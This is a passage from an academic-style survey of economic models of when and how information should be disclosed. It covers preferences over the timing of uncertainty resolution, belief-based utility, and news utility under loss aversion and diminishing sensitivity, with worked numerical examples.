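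Epstein and colleagues find this implausible. They ask readers to imagine giving up a quarter of everything they will ever consume for news they cannot use. They admit this is introspection but see no better test, since market data do not isolate the wish to know. Nor do they think anxiety can justify giving up so much. If waiting were painful, a person would tolerate a given risk better as its resolution drew near, and recursive preferences do not allow this change.

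Changing how the model treats risk can worsen the problem by raising the timing premium. Epstein and colleagues modeled an agent who gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes. Her timing premium was either about twice the Epstein-Zin agent's or far larger, depending on how they matched the two agents. In one case it rose from 0.9% to about 23%.

Ai and colleagues, who include Bansal and Yaron, recomputed the premia ten years later and got similar totals, 31% with slow-moving growth and steady volatility and 9.8% with independent growth. They also split the premium by horizon. With slow-moving growth, resolving the next 20 years of uncertainty is worth about 5% of lifetime consumption, and resolving the next 50 is worth roughly half of the total. Much of the premium is therefore for information about a future so remote that no actual controller could disclose it.

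Other papers change the agent's preferences. *The Importance of Timing Attitudes in Consumption-Based Asset Pricing Models* (Andreasen and Jørgensen, 2020) proposes a utility function that separates the attitude to timing from risk aversion and from the willingness to substitute consumption over time. *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty* (Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz, 2024) lets the agent be less averse to distant risks than to near ones. This model still explains the high return on stocks without an extreme preference for early resolution.

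A more basic doubt is whether asset prices reveal anything about timing preferences. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, compare the Epstein-Zin agent with one who has the same risk aversion and elasticity but is always indifferent to when she learns. If consumption growth is independent over time, the two agents produce the same asset returns, even though only the first would pay a timing premium. In other settings the indifferent agent may abandon her earlier plans, and Kubler and colleagues put the resulting loss at about 4% in an example with a risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of 1.5. Still, the matching returns mean that the calibrated premia are largely a by-product of the Epstein-Zin formula. A laboratory test by Meissner and Pfeiffer (2022) is consistent with this, since by Kubler and colleagues'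 account the premia it measured were negatively correlated with those the formula predicted.

Lu and colleagues tested whether people care when uncertainty resolves, using the real decisions of Harold Zuercher, who managed a fleet of buses and chose when to replace their engines. A new engine costs money now but settles early whether the bus will keep running, while keeping the old one leaves that uncertain. A preference for late resolution fit his choices best, and Lu and colleagues reject the hypothesis that timing did not matter to him. They estimate that he would have accepted a steady $120 a month in place of his uncertain revenue, compared with $61.60 under a model that ignores timing.

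The estimate comes from one man, who had good reasons to replace engines besides a dislike of news, so it depends heavily on the assumed formulas. Still, it is a reason not to assume that everyone wants to know early. Lu and colleagues suggest that the preference may depend on the stakes, with people more eager to hear early about good prospects than about very bad ones, such as a fatal disease.

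### Can such an agent gain from knowing less?

d'Addona (2018), in *Rational Ignorance in Long-run Risk Models*, reports what looks like a contradiction. He takes the long-run risk agent, whose parameters class her as preferring early resolution, and lets her commit never to use any information about the current trend in consumption growth. She ends up better off, by as much as if her lifetime consumption had risen by 43%. With an elasticity of 1 the gain is 35%, and with a risk aversion of 2 as well, in a different calibration, it is still more than 12%.

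She needs to commit to not looking at the trend, because if she expects to follow it in the future anyway, she would rather look today too. d'Addona shows that she can keep this commitment by treating a single look as ending it, so that she would always look afterward.

Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, explains that when risks are persistent, an agent can learn a lot about tomorrow's consumption from today's. But persistence also leaves her with no hedge, because a bad year tends to be followed by more bad years. An agent can like the information but dislike the persistence more.

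The two-year agent from before behaves this way. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether she consumes 100 in both years or 25 in both. She sees the toss at the start of year 1, and the prospect is worth 40 to her. If a separate toss decides each year's consumption and she sees the second only in year 2, the prospect is worth 42.2, even though she knows less in year 1. If she sees both tosses at the start of year 1, it is worth 44.4. She therefore prefers separate tosses to a single one, and prefers to see both early.

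Epstein and colleagues object that an earlier version of d'Addona's argument gives the supposedly ignorant agent a different consumption process, with no long-run risk, rather than just letting her observe less. They seem to be right. She still sees her own consumption every month, and a Bayesian would infer the trend from it, but in the calculation she treats growth as independent from month to month. A controller could not produce this gain in a receiver who updates correctly. It can move the two-year agent from 42.2 to 44.4 by choosing what she observes, but it cannot change the consumption process itself by replacing one coin with two.

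### The choice nobody sees

Ergin and Sarver show that φ, which we have so far treated as a basic taste, may instead reflect a hidden choice. Under their axioms, an agent prefers early resolution exactly when she behaves as if she takes some unobserved action between the first news and the last. She wants to know early because the information helps her choose that action well, though it looks useless to an economist who can't observe the action.

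The $100 gamble fits this reading exactly. Suppose the prize is a trip abroad that is worth little without preparation, such as learning some of the language. The receiver chooses an amount of preparation λ, which multiplies the utility of whatever she gets by λ but also reduces her payoff by 25λ². If she hears on Tuesday that she has won, she chooses λ = 2 and gets 2 × 100 − 100 = 100. If she hears that she has lost, she does nothing and gets 0, so her average is 50. If she has to wait until Friday, her best choice is λ = 1, which gives her 50 − 25 = 25 on average. For a certain but shorter trip worth 60, she chooses λ = 1.2 and gets 72 − 36 = 36. These values match those from φ(x) = x²/100. Someone who cannot see her studying would conclude that she likes early news for its own sake.

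The difference matters to a controller when circumstances change. If the course starts on Wednesday, disclosure on Thursday is no better for her than on Friday, and disclosure on Monday night is no better than on Tuesday. If the language school offers a full refund, she may stop caring about the date at all. A controller that had measured φ and relied on it would lose its influence.

The measured φ may not carry over to other gambles either. In the Kreps-Porteus model, only utilities matter, so a receiver who likes two outcomes equally does not mind when she learns which one she will get. Ergin and Sarver describe a family that is waiting for a school place and has to buy a house. Even if the two schools were equally good, the parents would want to know early so they could buy near the right one. Ergin and Sarver prove that a hidden action produces Kreps-Porteus preferences only if it scales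 the utility of every outcome by a common factor, as the preparation for the trip does. They conclude that the model fits a fairly limited set of circumstances.

The hidden action can also be thinking. Suppose two students apply to schools A and B. The first has priority at A and the second at B, and each gets the school she ranks first unless the other student has priority there and also ranks it first. If the second student ranks B first, the first student goes to A however she ranks the schools. Her ranking matters only if the second student ranks A first, which happens half the time. One school is worth 1 to her and the other 0. She could find out which is which by thinking, but that would lower her payoff by 0.3.

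If she has to rank the schools without knowing the other student's list, investigating would raise her expected payoff by only 0.25, less than the 0.3 she loses through the effort, so she guesses and expects 0.5. If she sees the other list first, she investigates when it matters and gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and otherwise still expects 0.5, for an average of 0.6. Running the whole procedure a month earlier would help the family with a house to buy but not her, because she would still have to rank the schools without seeing the other list. To help her, the administrator has to tell her which schools are open to her before she ranks them.

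A controller can tell these cases apart by removing the later choice. With nothing left to decide, a receiver who only wants to avoid needless thinking no longer cares when the information arrives, but the traveler still wants to hear on Tuesday.

None of this makes the calibrated premia easier to believe. Epstein and colleagues point out that one would need a concrete account of the hidden planning before accepting that it is worth a quarter of lifetime consumption. The theory also does not cover every kind of worry. Bracing for a result can count as a hidden action, but Ergin and Sarver assume that having more options never makes the agent worse off. Someone whose dread changes as the date approaches may violate this assumption by wanting to bind herself in advance.

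## Preferences over what one believes: anticipation, dread and temptation

A patient may dread a test result even though it won't affect what she does. She feels worse when she thinks she is probably ill than when she thinks she is probably well. Economists model such feelings with *belief-based utility*, which depends directly on what a person believes. A controller can affect her well-being by changing her beliefs, and can influence her choices by promising to tell her something or to keep quiet.

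### Games in which beliefs matter

Game theorists needed belief-based utility to study emotions such as guilt and pride, which depend on what other people think. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) pioneered the approach. A survey of the field, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020), gives the example of a traveler who feels guilty if she tips a taxi driver less than he expects. Her utility is the money she keeps, minus a multiple of the shortfall. Suppose she has $20, the multiple is 2, and she thinks the driver expects $5. Her utility is 15 if she tips $5 and 17 − 2 × 2 = 13 if she tips $3, so she tips $5. If a guidebook convinces her that drivers expect $8, she tips $8.

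Another of their examples, which simplifies a model by Bernheim (1994), shows that news arriving after everyone has chosen can still affect what they choose, which can't happen in an ordinary game. People's tastes in clothing range from 0 (drab) to 2 (bright), and the fashionable taste is 1. Each person dislikes wearing a color that doesn't suit his taste, and also dislikes having others think his taste is far from 1. If others can judge him only by his clothes, and would take any departure from 1 as a sign of extreme taste, everyone can end up wearing 1. But if everyone's true taste will be revealed afterward, conforming is pointless and each person wears what he likes.

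The 1989 framework covered only the beliefs players hold before the game begins. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended it to beliefs that change during play.

### Two patients who choose alike

Caplin and Leahy's 2001 model of "psychological expected utility" applies belief-based utility to a person's feelings about her own future, treating states of mind such as hope and anxiety as outcomes. *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (Caplin and Leahy, 2004) considers how much a policy maker should tell a citizen with such feelings. It shows that the answer requires more than the standard utility function that economists infer from people's choices.

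Patients' choices among tests can fail to reveal how they feel about their beliefs. Suppose two patients each have a 50% chance of an illness, and neither can act on what she learns. Let p be the probability of illness given what a patient knows. The first patient's utility is p − p², so she feels best when she is most uncertain. The second patient's is −p², so she feels worse as illness becomes more likely. Learning the truth takes the first from 0.25 to 0 and the second from −0.25 to an average of −0.5. Both lose 0.25, and they would rank all other tests in the same order too, because their utilities differ only by p, which averages 0.5 under any test.

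A kind doctor who knows that the result is good tells the second patient, because this raises her utility from −0.25 to 0, but not the first, because it would lower hers from 0.25 to 0. But the second patient knows that he would share good news, so she infers from his silence that she is ill. She therefore always learns the truth, though she would have preferred a doctor who never told her anything.

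Lipnowski and Mathevet avoid this difficulty by letting the controller commit to a policy before learning the state. Then only averages matter, so the same policy is best for both patients.

### Disliking news and still wanting it

In Lipnowski and Mathevet's model, the receiver's utility depends on her action and on her belief when she acts, so news that arrives afterward has no effect. The controller is benevolent. It wants to maximize her expected utility, which includes her feelings.

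An agent is *psychologically information-averse* if she dislikes information when her action is fixed, and *behaviorally information-averse* if she dislikes it even when she can act on it. A speaker who would rather not hear about typos in his slides when he can't fix them is psychologically averse. If he would want to know when he has his laptop at hand and can correct them, he is not behaviorally averse.

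Information is a gamble over the agent's beliefs, and a more informative signal spreads her possible beliefs further apart. Her attitude to it therefore depends on the curvature of her utility, just as her attitude to a money gamble does. For a fixed action, she dislikes information if her utility is concave in her belief and likes it if her utility is convex. When she can choose her action in response to the information, the same test applies to her utility from the best action at each belief.

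| Her attitude to information | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Likes it for its own sake | Tell her everything |
| Dislikes it for its own sake, but its usefulness always outweighs this | Tell her everything |
| Dislikes it even when she can use it | Tell her nothing |
| Dislikes it for its own sake, and its usefulness only sometimes outweighs this | Recommend an action, which may reveal part of the truth |

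Someone who likes information for its own sake likes it even more when she can use it. Lipnowski and Mathevet give the example of an agent who distrusts her own probabilities and guards against less favorable ones. Certainty removes that worry, so a benevolent controller should tell her everything.

They illustrate the conflict between feelings and usefulness with an agent who has to guess whether the state is 0 or 1. She may guess any number between 0 and 1, and she loses the square of her error. If she thinks the state is 1 with probability p, her best guess is p, and her expected loss is p(1 − p), the variance of her belief. She also gains k times that variance, because for positive k she enjoys not knowing. Her total utility is

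k × p(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (k − 1) × p(1 − p).

For any positive k, she would prefer to learn nothing if someone else had already fixed her guess. When she can choose her guess, information hurts her only if k is above 1. Suppose p starts at 0.5. With k = 0.5, she gets −0.125 if the controller says nothing and 0 if it tells her the truth, so it should tell her everything. With k = 2, she gets 0.25 if it says nothing and still 0 if it tells her the truth, so it should say nothing. At k = 1, all policies are equally good.

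A controller can use either preference to influence a different choice. Suppose a clinic knows the state and offers her a service worth 0.1. With k = 2, she comes if the clinic promises not to tell her the state, but stays away if it would tell her, because not knowing is worth 0.25 to her. With k = 0.5, she would even accept a visit that left her 0.1 worse off, apart from the information, but only if the clinic promised to tell her the state. The most she would give up for the right promise is the difference between k and 1, multiplied by the variance of her belief. If she is 90% sure of the state, this maximum is only 36% of its value at even odds.

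*Information Greenhouse* (2024) studies how to influence patients who avoid information because they expect it to hurt. It notes that doctors' disclosure habits already affect patients' decisions, even when nobody designed them to.

### Recommending an action

When the receiver has standard preferences, a controller never needs to send anything more complicated than a recommended action. It can replace each signal with a recommendation to take the action that signal would have led to, and she will comply. This result, the *revelation principle*, can fail when beliefs affect utility directly.

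Lipnowski and Mathevet's counterexample fits a viewer who is deciding whether to watch a recorded match. Let p be her probability that the home team won. Because she enjoys not knowing the result, watching is worth p(1 − p) minus 1/9 for her time. Skipping the match is worth 0. At p = 0.6, watching is worth 0.24 − 0.11 = 0.13, so she watches. Suppose a hint moves p to 0.9 with probability 5/8 or to 0.1 with probability 3/8. Either way, p(1 − p) falls to 0.09, which is less than 1/9, so she skips the match.

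Following the revelation principle, the controller would replace both versions of the hint with the advice "skip it". But if the viewer always gets this advice, it contains no information, so she still thinks the home team won with probability 0.6 and watches the match. An expected-utility maximizer who would take the same action at two beliefs would also take it at any belief in between. This viewer, however, skips the match when she is nearly sure of either result and watches it when she is uncertain.

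Even so, Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that a benevolent controller can always do its best for a psychologically averse agent by recommending actions. Suppose the controller takes a best policy and replaces each signal with the action the agent would have chosen after seeing it. If she complies, she acts as before but knows less, which she prefers. She would disobey only if another action were better still, but then the original policy would not have been the best. For example, the viewer gets 0 from the hint and 0.13 from disobeying the empty advice, so the hint cannot have been the best policy.

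A doctor can therefore tell such a patient to change her diet without giving the probability of each possible diagnosis. Sometimes the advice still reveals everything. For example, if the guesser's k is below 1, the controller recommends guessing 0 or 1, whichever is correct.

An agent who likes information for its own sake may need more than a recommendation. For example, if she hates uncertainty and has only one possible action, recommending that action gives her no information, but she would be better off knowing the state.

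Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that a more information-averse person should hear less when there are two possible states. For example, if a father-to-be is more averse than the mother to learning the baby's sex, the doctor can tell her as much as is best for her and let her decide how much to pass on. With more states, the rule can fail because someone who becomes more reluctant to hear about one subject may be better off hearing less about it and more about another.

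### Narrowing the search for the best policy

The graphical method from the prosecutor's case still works here. Because the controller shares the receiver's goals, the graph now shows the receiver's own utility at each belief when she acts optimally. The concave curve showing the best achievable result is hard to compute with many states, because its height at one belief can depend on the graph at all other beliefs.

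Lipnowski and Mathevet simplify the problem with a *posterior cover*, a collection of regions of beliefs on each of which the agent's utility is convex. She likes information within such a region, so the controller never needs to leave her belief in the middle of one and can tell her a little more to move it to a corner. The controller then only has to decide how often to produce each corner belief. With finitely many corners, this is a linear program, which computers solve easily.

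Her utility is often the sum of a practical part and an emotional part. The practical part is convex when she acts optimally, because useful information never hurts an expected-utility maximizer. The controller can therefore find the regions from the emotional part alone, before working out what she would do at each belief.

### All or nothing for someone who hates changing her mind

Lipnowski and Mathevet use this method to study cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of learning something that conflicts with what one already believes. In their example, a politician who campaigned on her view of the facts has to decide whether to go to war. She wants to decide well, but any public change in her belief hurts her in proportion to its size.

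Her emotional utility is a straight line on either side of her prior, which gives two regions whose endpoints are the prior and certainty in either direction. The best policy must therefore be full disclosure, silence, or a random choice between them, and randomizing can't beat the better of the two.

Suppose her prior is 0.5, she loses the square of her error, and each unit of change in her belief lowers her payoff by 0.4. Silence gives her an expected payoff of −0.25. Full disclosure moves her belief by 0.5 and removes all error, so it gives her −0.20. A hint that moves her belief to 0.25 or 0.75 gives her −0.2875, of which −0.10 comes from the change in belief and −0.1875 from the remaining error. The hint is worse than either extreme because it causes half as much discomfort as full disclosure but removes only a quarter of the expected squared error. If each unit of change lowers her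 payoff by more than 0.5, silence becomes the best policy.

This conclusion depends on discomfort growing in proportion to the change. Someone who can tolerate small contradictions but not large ones may do best with a hint. If her discomfort is instead 8 times the fourth power of the change, silence still gives her −0.25, the full truth gives her −0.5, and the same hint gives her about −0.22. A controller would need to know which kind of person it faced before ruling out partial disclosure.

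### Sparing someone temptation

Another application uses a model of self-control by Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in which resisting temptation lowers utility. A client can invest her money or spend it on a trip to Hawaii. Whatever the weather, investing adds 0.5 to her long-term utility and the trip adds nothing. But the better the weather is likely to be, the harder it is for her to resist the trip. If she knows it will be perfect, resisting lowers her utility by 1. The loss is 0.2 if the chance of rain is 40%, and zero if the chance is 50% or more.

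The chance of rain is 40%, and her adviser knows the forecast. If he says nothing, she invests and gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If he always tells her the forecast, she takes the trip 60% of the time, which is worth 0, and invests without regret 40% of the time, for an average of 0.2. The best policy is in between. When the weather will be perfect, there is a 1/3 chance that he tells her to take the trip. In all other cases, he tells her to invest.

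She hears "take the trip" 20% of the time and goes. The other 80% of the time she hears "invest", and the chance of rain is then 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 50%, just enough to remove the temptation. Her average is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The adviser has made her better off with information that is irrelevant to the return from investing. In the published version of the paper, Lipnowski and Mathevet conclude that a tempted agent "should not know what he is missing."

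How much the adviser should disclose depends on what the information is about. If he knows how the investment will perform, and this doesn't affect how tempting the trip is, he should tell her everything. If investing were worth more than 1 to her, she would never take the trip, so hearing about the weather could only make her regret staying home.

### False alarms for a patient who wants good news

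Lipnowski and Mathevet's last case is a patient who wants to hear good news about her health, but not news so bad that she can do little about it. Like the guesser above, she tries to match a state, which is 0 if she is healthy and 1 if she is ill. She does this by choosing a level of treatment, but no treatment is strong enough for someone who is certainly ill, so her choice has an upper limit.

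Suppose the limit is 0.4, her k is 0.25, and she has a 60% chance of being ill. She would choose the strongest treatment even without any news. A small amount of information wouldn't change that, so it would only upset her. But the doctor has two policies that are better than saying nothing.

| What the doctor does | Her possible beliefs in illness | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 60% | −0.220 |
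| Runs a weak test | 50% or 70% | −0.2225 |
| Tells her the truth | 0% or 100% | −0.216 |
| Runs a test with false positives | 0% or 80% | −0.210 |

Out of 100 such patients, 60 are ill and 40 are healthy. Under the best policy, all 60 ill patients test positive, along with 15 healthy ones. The other 25 test negative, learn that they are healthy and can skip treatment. Because of the 15 false positives, a patient who tests positive still has a 20% chance of being healthy. The policy has the same form as the prosecutor's investigation, but the doctor uses it to preserve some hope, and the patient knows the error rate in advance.

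She wouldn't want a more accurate second test after a positive result. She gets −0.28 at a belief of 80%, and would get −0.288 on average if she learned the truth. If she cared less about preserving her uncertainty, with a k of 0.16 or below, the doctor should avoid false positives and tell her the truth. The differences in the table are small, so a doctor who misjudged her k could easily pick the wrong policy.

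### What benevolence makes possible

The receiver follows a benevolent controller's recommendations because she would choose the same policy for herself, as the politician does when she decides which experts to consult. A controller with its own aims may need to explain more. For example, a flatmate who wants the television to himself could stop the viewer from watching the match by dropping the hint, but not by telling her to skip it. The convenient method for finding regions also depends on shared interests, because a self-interested controller's payoff can jump whenever the receiver changes her action.

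Even a kind doctor needs a way to commit to a disclosure policy, since he may be unable to keep good news to himself. Lipnowski and Mathevet suggest that giving patients a legal right to see their lab results can help. The doctor then can't select what to report after the fact, but he can still choose which test to run. This lets him carry out the policy with false positives, as long as he has a suitable test and doesn't privately learn more than it shows.

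A benevolent controller has a reason to withhold information from these agents because the information itself can hurt them. An agent's poor reasoning does not necessarily justify withholding information. *Inform and persuade* (2026) studies a benevolent expert advising someone who overlooks relevant facts or updates her beliefs incorrectly. Better information can make such a person worse off, but the expert's best policy is still full disclosure.

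Regulators face a harder problem than doctors because they usually have to give everyone the same information. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, note that graphic warnings on cigarettes may make life worse for people who keep smoking, and calorie labels may do the same for people who keep eating high-calorie food. If someone won't change her behavior, the information only makes her feel worse. Loewenstein and colleagues strongly support disclosure but argue that regulators should take this harm into account. They also expect calorie labels to change what restaurants offer more than what customers order, so a customer who hates the labels might still benefit from them.

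## News utility: gains and losses from changes in belief

Two patients learn that they each have a 30% chance of an illness. The one who had feared 60% is relieved, and the one who had expected 5% is shaken. A utility function that depends only on their current beliefs assigns them the same utility. In theories of *news utility*, people react instead to the change in their beliefs, so a rise in expected future consumption feels good and a fall feels bad.

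The standard model comes from *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009). In each period, a person gets ordinary utility from what she consumes and *gain-loss utility* from comparing what she now expects to consume, today and later, with what she expected one period ago. She is *loss-averse*, meaning bad news hurts her more than equally large good news pleases her. Since her beliefs must average out to the prior, the controller can only decide how large the pieces of news are and when they come.

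### Why loss aversion favors a single announcement

Take a prize worth 1 unit of utility. In the simplest version of the model, a rise of x in her chance of winning gives her x, and a fall of x costs her λ times x, where λ is greater than 1. On average, the rises and falls cancel out, so each makes up half of the total movement she expects. Her expected news utility is therefore

−½ × (λ − 1) × (expected total movement of her belief).

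The agent wants her belief to move as little as possible in total. It has to get from the prior to the truth, and the shortest way is a single step. If her belief rises before it falls to the truth, it moves further in total because the fall must also reverse the rise.

In the box gamble, her chance of winning starts at 1/3. If all the boxes open together, it rises by 2/3 with probability 1/3 and falls by 1/3 with probability 2/3, for an expected movement of 4/9. If they open one at a time, the first box moves her belief by 2/9 on average and the second by 1/3, for a total of 5/9. Her expected news utility is negative either way, but 25% worse when the boxes open one at a time.

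Kőszegi and Rabin prove for a prize-or-nothing gamble that merging two pieces of news always helps such a person, provided that neither piece arrives later than before. In the model, her expected utility falls without limit as the pieces become smaller and more numerous, yet many investors check their portfolios every day and many sports fans follow the score. Kőszegi and Rabin call this implication unrealistic and attribute it mainly to their simplifying assumption that a person's point of comparison adjusts completely after one period. They add that people may also be curious, or may simply enjoy following a game.

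### Early hints and bundled news

News about next year's consumption may hurt less than news about today's. Kőszegi and Rabin allow for this with a weight γ, between 0 and 1, on news that arrives before the consumption it concerns. If γ is below 1, a loss-averse person would rather learn everything early, when bad news hurts less.

An early hint can make her better or worse off, depending on its accuracy and on γ. Suppose she has an even chance of the prize, losses count twice as much as gains, and the controller could give her an early signal that is right 75% of the time. Without the signal, she expects a news utility of −1/4 on the day of the prize. With it, she expects −γ/8 when the signal arrives and −3/16 on the day, so she wants the signal only if γ is below 1/2. If the signal is right just 55% of the time, she wants it only if γ is below 0.1. The immediate pain is proportional to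 how far the signal moves her belief, but the reduction in later pain is proportional to the square of that distance, so for any positive γ, a weak enough hint makes her worse off.

That changes once she has had other news in the same period. Suppose she has just learned that her chance has dropped from 50% to 30%. A further signal that moves it to 20% or 40%, with equal odds, makes today's loss larger or smaller but cannot turn it into a gain. On average the signal leaves today's loss unchanged, and it leaves her less uncertainty to resolve later. Kőszegi and Rabin predict that an investor who would rather not monitor her retirement savings will start looking for details once unavoidable news reaches her.

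A controller can use the same effect to change a choice. For example, an agent might be offered a bet that wins $11 or loses $10 at even odds, with each dollar worth one unit of utility and losses counting double. If she will hear the result on its own, the bet adds $0.50 on average to what she can consume, but its expected news utility is ½ × 11 − ½ × 20 = −4.5, so she declines. If she will instead hear the result only as part of an annual statement that will raise or lower her expected wealth by about $10,000, the bet slightly changes the size of a large gain or loss. On average, it adds 0.5 to her news utility in a good year and 1 in a bad year, so she accepts. Kőszegi and Rabin predict roughly neutral attitudes to small risks in such cases. They also acknowledge experiments in which people judged two gambles separately despite knowing they would hear both results together, so bundling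 may work less well in practice than in the model.

### Good news in pieces, bad news at once

In the formula so far, a 50-point rise in her chance is exactly twice as good as a 25-point rise. Psychologists have long suspected that people react less than proportionally to large changes, a pattern known as *diminishing sensitivity*. Kőszegi and Rabin included it in their general model but derived most of their results without it. Duraj and He (2024) work out what it implies for disclosure in *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news*.

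Suppose that the feeling equals the square root of the size of the change in her belief. A single rise of 0.5 then gives her about 0.71, while two rises of 0.25 in separate periods give her 0.5 each, or 1 in total. She therefore gets more pleasure from good news when it arrives in pieces and, for the same reason, more pain from bad news.

*Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (Duraj and He, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with two people who change how they get their news. Ann has interviewed for her dream job. If the firm wants her, its email could come on any weekday next week, but a rejection would come only on Friday. Each day without an email would therefore disappoint her a little, so she sets up a filter that holds the firm's emails until five o'clock on Friday.

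Suppose she has a 50% chance of getting the job, and an offer is equally likely to come on each of the five days. If she hears nothing, her chance falls to 44% on Monday, 38% on Tuesday, 29% on Wednesday, 17% on Thursday and 0% on Friday. Under the square-root formula, these five drops reduce her news utility by a total of 1.55. With the filter, a rejection reduces it by only 0.71.

Bob phones a relative abroad once a week. She is now in quarantine after possible exposure to a virus. If she is infected, she will suddenly fall ill within the week, so if she is still well at the next weekly call, she is safe. Bob starts phoning every day. Each day she is well, he gets a small piece of good news, and if she falls ill, he gets all the bad news in one call.

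Duraj and He prove that both are right, given their tastes. For a person with diminishing sensitivity, gradual bad news with sudden good news is always worse than hearing everything at once, whether or not she is loss-averse. Gradual good news with sudden bad news is better than hearing everything at once if she has little or no loss aversion. This condition is needed because gradual good news sometimes raises hopes that later bad news dashes, and loss aversion makes that more painful.

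### A two-period example

A receiver has an even chance of a prize and will learn the outcome in one or two steps. The controller can choose among three policies. Under the first, good news raises her chance to 75% and then to 100%, while bad news takes it straight to 0. Under the second, she learns everything in one step. Under the third, bad news lowers her chance to 25% and then to 0, while good news takes it straight to 100%. The table uses the square-root formula, first with gains and losses weighted equally and then with losses multiplied by 2.25.

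| Policy | Her chance of winning | Probability | News utility, equal weights | News utility, losses × 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual good news | 50%, 75%, 100% | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 50%, 75%, 0% | 1/6 | −0.37 | −1.45 |
| | 50%, 0% | 1/3 | −0.71 | −1.59 |
| | *Average* | | **0.20** | **−0.27** |
| All at once | 50%, 100% | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | 50%, 0% | 1/2 | −0.71 | −1.59 |
| | *Average* | | **0.00** | **−0.44** |
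| Gradual bad news | 50%, 100% | 1/3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | 50%, 25%, 100% | 1/6 | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| | 50%, 25%, 0% | 1/2 | −1.00 | −2.25 |
| | *Average* | | **−0.20** | **−0.93** |

The first policy beats a single announcement mainly because a winner gets two pieces of good news instead of one. It even helps a loser whose hopes it raises. She gains 0.5 from the false hope, and falling from 75% instead of 50% adds only 0.16 to her loss if gains and losses count equally, or 0.36 if losses count 2.25 times as much. Under the third policy, a winner whose chance first drops to 25% does worse than she would with a single announcement, because part of her later gain only makes up for the earlier fall.

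With the straight-line formula, the first and third policies would be equally good because her belief moves by the same amount under both. A single announcement would be better than either.

The square root is convenient, but its exponent of 0.5 makes sensitivity diminish very quickly. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated an exponent of 0.88 from choices between money gambles. With that exponent and a loss weight of 2.25, the first policy gives her −0.354, slightly worse than the −0.340 from a single announcement. Duraj and He show that for any such power function, some policy of gradual good news still does better than a single announcement, however loss-averse she is. With these values, however, the best two-step version raises her chance to about 98% before the final step and gains her only 0.002. A controller that relied on gradual good news without measuring the person's sensitivity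 could easily make her worse off.

The results also depend on how people compare old and new expectations. Duraj and He assume the receiver compares averages. Kőszegi and Rabin mostly assume she compares the worst outcomes she now expects with the worst she expected before, the second-worst with the second-worst, and so on. With only two possible outcomes, each of these comparisons involves either no change or the whole prize. No piece of news feels small, so diminishing sensitivity has no effect, and a single announcement is still best for a loss-averse person. With three or more outcomes, Duraj and He prove that some gradual policy beats a single announcement under this comparison as well.

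### Changing a choice

Suppose the receiver can choose between the gamble and a sure option worth 0.6. Her outcome utility is 1 if she wins the prize and 0 if she loses, so the gamble is worth 0.5 before any news utility. If gains and losses count equally, its total value under the three policies is 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. She gambles if the controller promises gradual good news and takes the sure option otherwise.

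If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the totals are 0.23, 0.06 and −0.43, and she takes the sure 0.6 whatever the controller promises. The controller can still change her choice if the sure option is worth less, such as 0.15. She would then take the gamble with gradual good news but not with a single announcement.

These figures add news utility to outcome utility on the same scale, without discounting. They assume that she knows the disclosure policy when she chooses and has not yet formed expectations about either option, so the choice itself is not news and the sure option never gives her any news. Kőszegi and Rabin use a similar assumption for decisions that people make well before the outcome, knowing that their choice will shape their expectations.

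The timing of the choice can change what she chooses. Suppose she has been counting on the gamble with gradual good news when someone unexpectedly offers her the sure 0.6. Accepting raises her expected outcome from 0.5 to 0.6, and this surprise adds √0.1, or about 0.32, to her utility. The sure option now totals 0.92 against 0.70 for the gamble, so she takes it. If she has been counting on the sure option instead, giving it up lowers her utility by 0.32, so the gamble is worth only 0.39, less than the sure 0.6. In this example, a controller that wants her to gamble has to reach her before she comes to expect either option.

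She must also foresee how the news will make her feel. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that people often underestimate how much a change in circumstances will change their preferences, and that this would weaken any behavior aimed at managing future gains and losses.

Duraj and He show that news utility can make someone refuse a free chance at a prize, because a small chance will probably end in disappointment. Under the square-root formula with gains and losses weighted equally, a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning adds 0.10 to her expected utility from outcomes. If she hears the result in one step, her expected news utility is −0.19, so she declines the ticket. Suppose the controller instead promises to give her early news that half the time raises her chance to 20% and otherwise tells her she has lost, with the final result revealed later. Her expected news utility is then −0.09, so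 she narrowly accepts. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and she hears the result in one step, she refuses any free ticket with less than about a 47% chance of winning. That seems far too cautious for most people, which is another reason to doubt such strong curvature.

### Spreading news over more dates

With more dates, the controller can keep good news coming only by sometimes letting the agent's hope rise when the truth is bad. If all bad news came on the first day, an agent who heard none that day would know that she had won, and there would be no good news left to spread over the later days.

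Duraj and He compute the best policy for five periods, using the square-root formula, even odds of winning and losses weighted 1.5. If she is going to win, her chance rises from 50% to 56%, 63%, 72%, 83% and finally 100%. If she is going to lose, her chance follows the same path until a random date, when the controller tells her the truth. These chances are almost the same as if bad news were equally likely to arrive in each of the five periods. The best policy gives her an expected news utility of about 0.44, compared with −0.18 for a single announcement.

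With this formula, the controller could raise the agent's utility without limit by splitting news into ever smaller pieces. Duraj and He avoid this by fixing the number of periods and interpreting each as the time a person needs to take in a piece of news and feel its effect. How much the controller can gain therefore depends on how quickly the agent absorbs news, which the theory does not specify.

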